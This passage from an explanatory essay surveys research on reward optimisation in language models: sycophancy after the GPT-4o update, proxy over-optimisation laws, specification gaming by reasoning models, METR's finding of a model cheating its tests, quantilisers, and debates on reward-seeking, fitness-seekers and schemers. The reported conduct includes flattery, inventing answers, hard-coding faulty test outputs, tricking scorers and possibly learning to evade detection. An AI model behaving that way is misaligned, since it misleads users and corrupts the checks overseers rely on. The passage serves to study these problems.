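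No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues accept that the feedback in some settings was unrealistic for most people, but they argue that a small susceptible minority is enough. The experiment also provides little evidence about long horizons. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

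Before the release, evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data, so OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward.

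OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. According to Carroll and colleagues' analysis, this should help if users tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait, but could make matters worse if flattery makes them want more.

### Evidence from real users

Experiments with people support part of this account. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured the effect of sycophancy in live conversations about personal conflicts. After adjusting for factors such as personality and attitudes to AI, it estimated that sycophantic replies lowered people's willingness to repair the conflict by 0.51 points on the study's rating scale and raised their belief that they were in the right by 1.06 points.

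Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 0.38 higher for quality and their own likelihood of using the model again 0.51 higher. A reward based on these ratings would therefore reinforce replies that made people less willing to reconcile. Participants reported only what they would do, which may differ from what they did later.

Longer-term effects are harder to measure. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each participant was randomly assigned a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a profile of them based on a survey, or one with no personal information. How competent and useful participants found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how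 they sought advice and shared information.

Every group used a chatbot, so the study cannot show how these attitudes would have changed over five days without one. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence requires that comparison.

Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which tailoring arguments to a person's background or initial opinion had little effect compared with the model's size, training and rhetorical strategy. This suggests that models can influence political opinions without knowing much about the individual. It doesn't rule out the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found, where a small group responded very differently from everyone else.

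### Learning when the surroundings change

People's surroundings can change even if their preferences don't. When the transition probabilities and rewards are fixed, an optimal policy need not depend on the date, so an agent can learn until it finds a good policy and then stop. If the probabilities change, that policy may no longer be optimal. The usual proofs that learning converges also no longer apply, because the values the agent is estimating keep changing.

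Predictable changes are easy to handle. If a street closes every Sunday, adding the day of the week to the state makes the transition probabilities fixed again. Unannounced roadworks are harder. Suppose the delivery robot's usual route has earned 10 points a day for 100 days, and another route reliably earns 6. Roadworks then reduce the usual route's reward to 0. If the robot averages all its past rewards on that route, its estimate takes 67 days to fall below 6, at which point it switches to the other route. If it instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, it switches after 5 days.

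An estimate that adapts quickly is less accurate when nothing changes. If daily rewards vary at random, the long-run average settles, but the faster estimate keeps fluctuating. The robot also has to try the old route occasionally, or it will never detect that the roadworks are over.

Abel and colleagues criticise how researchers often treat learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. They want researchers also to study agents that keep adapting, which is the aim of *continual reinforcement learning*. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to evaluate such agents and whether standard measures still apply. One such measure is *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. Over 100 days before the roadworks and 100 days after, the best fixed route earns 1,200 points, while switching routes on the right day earns 1,600. An agent could therefore have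 no regret compared with the best fixed route and still earn 400 points less than it could have.

Language models also need to adapt as facts, tools and users change. A reward model can become less accurate even when people's preferences stay the same, because the policy starts producing responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Continual training on conversations is one way to keep a model up to date. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model adapted to a user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly replies. It beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in more than 95% after 200.

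In another test, an 8-billion-parameter model learned three preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and retained the earlier ones. The preferences were compatible, so retaining all three was the right result. But if a user's new preference contradicts an old one, the model has to give up the old one.

Continual learning can also bring back the incentive to influence users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) continually personalises a model by training it on users' immediate reactions together with their long-term history. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate it, so it can't exploit their individual weaknesses. A user's history could give the model such information about the user. Training on users' latest reactions also moves the objective closer to real-time reward, which avoids locking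 in old preferences but can favour creating new ones that are easier to satisfy.

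## What happens when an imperfect reward is maximised

The standard model assumes that a system should maximise whatever reward it receives. This would be right by definition if the reward captured everything the designers wanted. In practice, graders overlook hidden errors, reward models learn from too few comparisons, and unit tests miss cases. The reward used in training is then a *proxy reward*, which differs from the *true reward* that would capture what the designers want. How hard to maximise a proxy is a separate question from how to write one.

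Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the usual warning: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In reinforcement learning, researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system scores high on the proxy in a way its designers did not intend. In a well-known 2016 case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items and never finished the course.

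### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. The pair of reward functions is *unhackable* if no switch between policies does this.

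Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but is truly worth more. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room, because no set of rooms scores higher on the proxy than a set that is truly worth more.

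This no longer holds once the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Cleaning only the attic half the time, and nothing otherwise, averages 0.5 on both, so it has a higher proxy return but a lower true return.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. A pair of rewards is unhackable over all policies, including random ones, only if both rewards rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same return. The proof uses the same linearity as Skalse and Abate's. If neither condition holds, some small change in how often the policy takes each action in each state raises one return and lowers the other, and a policy that gives every action some probability can change in any direction. The result still holds among only the policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly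 deterministic.

For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a small environment, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. This result is of little help for language models, which sample their tokens at random. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They add that a reward for a narrow task is a hackable proxy for people's broader values.

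They also admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable if some policy has a low proxy return and a very high true one, even if training would never find that policy. They give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Hackability doesn't mean that hacking will happen. In an earlier study they describe, Pan and colleagues built proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

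*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, uses a less demanding standard. It covers proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and defines a proxy as hackable only if maximising it gives a lower true return than the base policy. The correlation can fail to hold because it describes only the base policy's behaviour, and maximising the proxy changes that behaviour.

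### Why pressure widens the gap

Even random errors make a high score misleading. Suppose a reward model scores 100 equally good responses, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response is no better than the rest, but its score is too high by about 2.5 on average.

If the responses also differ in quality, selection picks up both quality and error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where both are normally distributed and independent. The expected true reward rises with the proxy score at a rate of

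Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, responses that score 4 points above the mean on the proxy are, on average, 2 points above the mean in true reward. Selecting harder still gives better responses, but the gap between proxy and true reward keeps growing. This effect explains why the true reward lags behind the proxy, but not why it eventually falls.

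Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving away from the data on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model would learn to score answers by their length. Training would then make answers longer than any in the data, to the point where extra length no longer helps. A related problem arises when length and quality have a common cause, such as how much information an answer contains, because padding makes an answer longer without adding information.

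A capable system might also manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this, and warned that their results might not extend to models that could do it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that such manipulation is especially hard to observe at low levels of optimisation, because it may appear only once optimisation is powerful enough.

### Over-optimisation curves

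Measuring the gap between a proxy and the true reward requires knowing both, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

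They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy's favourite is kept. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward followed the curves

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

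where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. With illustrative constants of α = 1 and β = 0.1, best-of-n gives:

| d | Gain, αd | Loss, βd² | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 14.4 | −2.4 |

The true reward peaks at d = 5. At d = 10 it is back to its starting value, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before training. These constants make the arithmetic easy but are not realistic, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. The experiments used up to n = 60,000 samples, or a d of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula using data only up to n = 1,000, so the larger runs tested its predictions beyond that data.

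Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward and found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fitted the results of these methods. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

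Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

While K is less than log M, the gain rises with √K, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

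Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak reward depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. In the tests on larger proxies, √log M fitted better than log M.

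If the gain is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons support would take a trillion comparisons. This result also relies on a gold model in place of people. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train the policies themselves.

### When errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail if the proxy's errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than exponentially with its size.

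Suppose the reference model very occasionally produces a response that the proxy overrates by x points. A new policy behaves like the reference model except that it produces such responses with probability 10/x. This raises the average proxy reward by about 10 points, whatever x is. The table compares the KL divergence when the reference model produces these responses with probability 1/x² (a heavy tail) and with probability e⁻ˣ (a light tail).

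| Size of error, x | Probability under the new policy | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the policy always needs about 10 units of divergence to gain its 10 points. With the heavy tail, the divergence needed approaches zero as the errors get larger. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence. Nearly all its responses are the same as the reference model's, so its true reward may be no higher. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*.

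Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty enough can raise the true reward to any level. Independence is a strong assumption, and they say that real reward models seem to violate it.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. When they searched for text that the larger model overrated, they found only modest scores on extremely improbable text. Using the best such text 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward. Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and these models are small and old by present standards. The proof also shows only that bad policies with high scores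 exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence.

Limiting the size of the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. A pass-or-fail check sets such a limit, since its error can't exceed 1 point, but a wrong response that passes still gets the same reward as a correct one. A KL penalty preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses. If the reference model is four times as likely to give a wrong response that passes as a correct one, the optimal policy will be too, whatever the size of the penalty.

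### Specification gaming in reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models largely with such checks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured how often these models exploit flawed checks after training. They call an action *specification gaming* if it scores highly but is not what the model's developers or users intended.

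The eight settings include three that involve coding or a command line. In one setting, a model has to complete several written tasks, but the file for one of them is empty, and the evaluation checks only that every answer has the right format. A model games the specification if it invents an answer without reporting the empty file. In another setting, one of the tests for a program requires a wrong output, so a model can pass every test only by making its program produce that output.

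All the frontier models in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared four open models with versions that had gone through further reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier version. The average increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones.

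Some of this increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier versions often made too little progress on the complicated tasks to have a chance to cheat. One pair differed by a round of DPO as well as reinforcement learning. The researchers could not tell whether the models had learned to cheat during training or had become more likely to notice loopholes through general practice at reasoning. Giving models more room to reason had a weaker effect. All six models with adjustable effort cheated more at the high setting than at the low one, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

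In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran a more controlled test by adapting the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid environments from 2017, so that language models could play them as text. In some of these environments, the reward the agent observes differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. The prompts gave the grid and the available actions but did not explain the objective.

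| Environment | Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret these results as reward hacking, but the label fits some of them poorly. In Absent Supervisor, the models took a forbidden shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, so they were not exploiting its absence. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed the laps as intended and earned more of both rewards, so GPT-5-mini's loop was a poor strategy even for maximising the proxy reward.

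The missing instructions also affected performance. When Çağatan and Zhao told a different Qwen3 model that its goal was to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0. That was still less than half the score Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told the goal.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. The observed reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. Changing the prompts, assigning credit more finely and encouraging more varied actions did not solve the problem. They explain that the models were competent enough at the start to settle on a rewarding strategy before discovering a safer one. More exploration would help in environments like Boat Race, where the safer strategy also earns more observed reward. If the safer strategy earns less, training would discourage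 it even after the model had found it.

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what models can do. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its usual software. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task did not allow. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

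| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR's other evidence suggested the model was not far beyond the state of the art, so the highest estimate probably reflects cheating more than ability. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. A model can cheat in these ways without having reward as its goal.

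### Stopping early, ensembles and better checks

The over-optimisation curves suggest stopping near the peak of the true reward. Developers cannot locate this peak from the proxy, because the proxy keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall. They need a separate measure, such as fresh human ratings, or a rule for setting the limit in advance. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow in line with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, this gives a limit of about 8, which best-of-n reaches when n is about 8,000. But p is a simplification in their model, and developers cannot measure it directly.

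In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. It raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, though they warn that this could depend on the training settings. *Correlated Proxies* proposes penalising changes in which states the policy visits, because a small change in action probabilities can lead to very different states. Kwa and colleagues respond that a KL penalty on visited states would also fail if the errors were heavy-tailed.

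Refitting the reward model on the policy's new responses deals with the problem more directly. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a true reward βd log k higher than with one round. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, where the true reward peaks in a single round, four rounds would raise it from about 1.4 to 3.2. This assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

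An *ensemble* uses several reward models and gives a response a high reward only if they agree that it is good, for example by taking the lowest score. If three models give a response 9, 3 and 2 points, its reward is 2, so an error in one model does little damage. This doesn't remove errors that all the models share. If all three learned from data in which longer answers were better, they will all overrate padding. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. In one of these studies, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking.

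For tasks with verifiable rewards, developers can repair the check when they find an exploit, and they can also change the instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried telling models to skip any task they could not do. This reduced the rate of gaming to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model in the setting with the empty file, but it worked less well in the programming settings. Explicitly forbidding the exploit reduced the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already rarely cheated. However, developers rarely know every exploit in advance, so they could not write such precise instructions.

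Better checks can also hide the problem, because training that penalises detected cheating favours both honest solutions and cheating that the checks miss. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt enough for people to notice. If future models showed much less of this misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that deliberately stops short of maximising. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's agent, called a *quantiliser*, starts from a reasonably safe base distribution of actions, such as the trades people normally make. It ranks these actions by the proxy and chooses at random from the top fraction q,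 keeping their relative probabilities.

If D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, the quantiliser's probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. For any harm c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 100 times at q = 0.01. If one normal trade in a million causes a crash, at most one in 10,000 of the quantiliser's trades will cause one on average. A maximiser would cause a crash every time if the trade that causes it had the highest score. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is or where the proxy goes wrong.

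This limit also holds for heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example with x = 1,000, a policy with a KL divergence of only 0.08 made the overrated responses 10,000 times as likely. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could make them at most 100 times as likely, so they would add no more than 0.1 points to the average reward instead of 10. Best-of-n similarly cannot make any response more than n times as likely.

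The same limit applies to good actions. If the base distribution solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in 10,000. A smaller q allows better results but weakens the guarantee. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. It leaves open how to estimate the expected error and how to decide how much risk to accept.

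A developer can approximate a quantiliser by sampling 1,000 responses and choosing one at random from the ten that score highest. Training a model to behave like one is harder, and a comment in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter describes it as an open problem. The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If it quantilises each step separately at q = 0.01, a harmful sequence of three steps can become up to a million times as likely as under the base distribution. Applying the method once to complete plans keeps the factor at 100, but before it starts, the agent then has to commit to a plan that includes its responses to whatever might happen.

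## Do trained systems pursue reward?

By construction, the policy-gradient formula strengthens behaviour that earned reward. Whether the trained system goes on to earn a high reward depends on how well training worked and on whether its new situation resembles those it was trained in. Neither the strengthening nor a high reward shows whether the system acts in order to get reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin. The table compares this agent with two hypothetical ones, one that pursues the coin and one that pursues reward. All three know where everything is and what earns reward.

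| The agent aims at | Training: coin on the right | Coin moved to the left | Coin on the left, but only a switch in the middle gives reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| running right | goes right, rewarded | goes right, no reward | goes right, no reward |
| the coin | goes right, rewarded | goes left, rewarded | goes left, no reward |
| reward | goes right, rewarded | goes left, rewarded | goes to the switch, rewarded |

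All three agents behave identically during training and earn the same reward, so a learning algorithm cannot use reward to select among them. Only the agent that goes to the switch is pursuing reward.

### Reward as a cause rather than a goal

In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce *reward optimisers*. He used this term for agents that would reliably rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without getting reward.

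In one of his examples, a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens the computations that deal with them. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates. But its training has never strengthened a computation that aims at the button, so this knowledge alone gives the robot no reason to press the button. A robot that aims to clear up rubbish has a reason not to press it, since doing so would train the robot to press buttons instead.

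Under certain conditions, learning provably ends in an optimal policy, which would press the reward button if that yielded more reward. Turner replies that real agents don't meet those conditions. Value iteration passes the value of a distant reward back through every state that leads to it. A real agent learns only from what it has tried, just as an intensely rewarding drug doesn't shape the habits of someone who never takes it.

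Turner also argues that training can select for reward without producing systems that pursue it. If the only rewarded goal is also the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that have fitness as their goal.

He concludes that designers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and ask how a series of rewards will shape the network's internal workings. If he is right, whether a reward can express a goal matters less than it seems. A reward for reaching the coin ranks policies exactly as the designer wants, yet it still produced an agent that runs to the right rather than seeking the coin.

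The argument is about policy-gradient methods, in which the policy doesn't receive the reward as an input. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an internet forum, cites an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The objection is convincing for agents that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Editing the reward function that such an agent uses can change its next action without further training, whereas the same edit would affect a policy-gradient agent only after new updates had changed its parameters. The distinction is less clear for language models, which are trained with policy gradients but can also plan in their written reasoning.

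### Turner's later view

In a later restatement, Turner argues that language models that cheat on tests do not refute his view. He says a model that hard-codes the expected outputs of unit tests has found an unintended way to do the task, which is different from raising the reward signal for its own sake. As evidence he cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic gradually led Claude towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

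That figure covers only tampering. A system could also pursue reward by choosing whichever ordinary action it expected to score best, and Turner concedes that researchers had no reliable test for this. A model's written reasoning is ambiguous too. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating how AI systems talk in its training text, seeking reward as a means to some other goal, or seeking reward for its own sake.

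Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022. He originally assumed that an agent early in training knows nothing about reward, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They have also read that clever AI systems always want reward, and may come to fit that description. He also now thinks developers could easily make a model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

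He still predicts that standard training won't produce a reward optimiser without such help. He would admit he was wrong if a published result showed a trained system both choosing reward over the task more than 70% of the time in diverse settings and trying to influence the reward signal.

### The case for a simple goal

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives reasons to expect reward-seeking. Pursuing reward is a single goal that applies to every training task, and training may favour patterns of thought that are useful in many situations. For instance, a habit of working out what will score well, and doing that, helps a model with mathematics, programming and writing, so training strengthens it more often than a habit of checking algebra, which helps only with mathematics.

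Turner answers that training on many tasks selects just as strongly for doing those tasks. Neither argument is decisive as long as the reward matches what the designers want, because a system that pursues reward and one that pursues the tasks themselves score equally well.

When some rewards are faulty, a model that pursues reward can outscore one that does what the user asked. If 5 out of 100 programming tasks have tests that require a wrong output, a model that always writes the requested program passes 95 tasks, while one that aims for a passing grade can pass all 100. On the faulty tasks, GRPO penalises the requested program whenever another program sampled for the same task passes. But a model with a narrow habit of satisfying every test it sees would also pass all 100. Faulty rewards therefore favour cheating, but a further argument, such as the one from simplicity, is needed to show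 that they favour a general pursuit of reward.

### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several related goals equally seriously. It uses the term *fitness-seeker* for a system that aims to be selected by training, or aims at a close cause of selection, such as reward. The table shows what idealised fitness-seekers would do if developers credibly offered them maximum reward for misbehaving openly. It also includes schemers, which are not fitness-seekers, for comparison.

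| System | What it aims at | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Reward for the current episode | Accepts |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | The return that follows its current action | Accepts if that action earns the reward |
| Influence-seeker | Shaping what the AI does once developers deploy it | Declines, since developers would remove it |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that being selected would serve | Declines for the same reason |

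When a language model gets one undiscounted reward at the end of a response, the return that follows each action equals the reward for the whole episode, so a system that aims at either one behaves the same way. The two goals can lead to different behaviour if developers reward actions separately, or if they limit how far each update can change an action's probability, as PPO does.

A schemer has to reason that it should seek selection only while this serves its long-term goal. Since training never requires it to stop seeking selection, Redwood Research suggests that this extra reasoning might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

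The offer in the table is informative only if the system believes it. A reward-seeker might suspect that the developers would interrupt it and train against whatever it had started to do. Training against visible reward-seeking could also favour influence-seekers, which are harder to detect because they avoid revealing themselves.

Redwood Research doesn't claim that training is certain to produce fitness-seekers. A patchwork of narrower motives could fit the training tasks equally well, and real systems would probably have mixed motives. Its argument establishes which goals are compatible with a high score, but experiments are needed to determine which of them training produces.

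### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, measures reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. This definition is broader than Turner's. It doesn't require tampering, and the grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor after release.

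The researchers first looked for signs of reward-seeking in two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in its training. In tests designed to reveal it, the checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts, and their final actions targeted the grader in 39 to 42%, so some of the behaviour does not appear in the written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an August 2026 investigation with METR, Greenblatt (2026) reported that OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation had spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats.

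One simple experiment is to state the grader's preferences in the prompt. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes prompts in which a supposed grader tells the model he gives hedging low scores, and one version adds that he is off duty and isn't scoring the conversation. But a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated conflicting preferences in a prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, so it looked loyal to the user while still trying to please a grader.

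They therefore changed the model's beliefs through *synthetic document fine-tuning*. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, from an imaginary world in which a chosen claim is true. The model under test then learns to predict this text, as it did with real text in pretraining. The documents describe what graders and other people prefer but never how AI systems behave, so they contain no AI behaviour for the model to copy.

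A belief about the grader alone would be hard to interpret. A model that learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the Python programming language, might write more of them because it infers that users like them too. Each fine-tuned model therefore learns about two parties who disagree. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

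gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. If the two copies use them in 70% and 30% of programs, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero, and one that followed users would have a negative gap.

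When averaging across tests, the researchers compare log-odds rather than percentages. Increases from 50% to 60% and from 90% to 93% count about equally because both multiply the odds by about 1.5, even though the second has less room to grow.

Besides comprehensions, the experiments covered the choice between single and double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors gracefully or stops at once. None of these choices has a right answer. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Each copy trained on 9,200 documents, half for each of two parties.

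To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On the three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the models trained to please the grader or the leadership, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. Training did move the model towards users, but not far enough for them to come first. This makes the measure more trustworthy for comparing a model before and after training than for identifying the party it follows most.

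### Early and late versions of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run meant to make o3 more capable, with no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, every style choice and both directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

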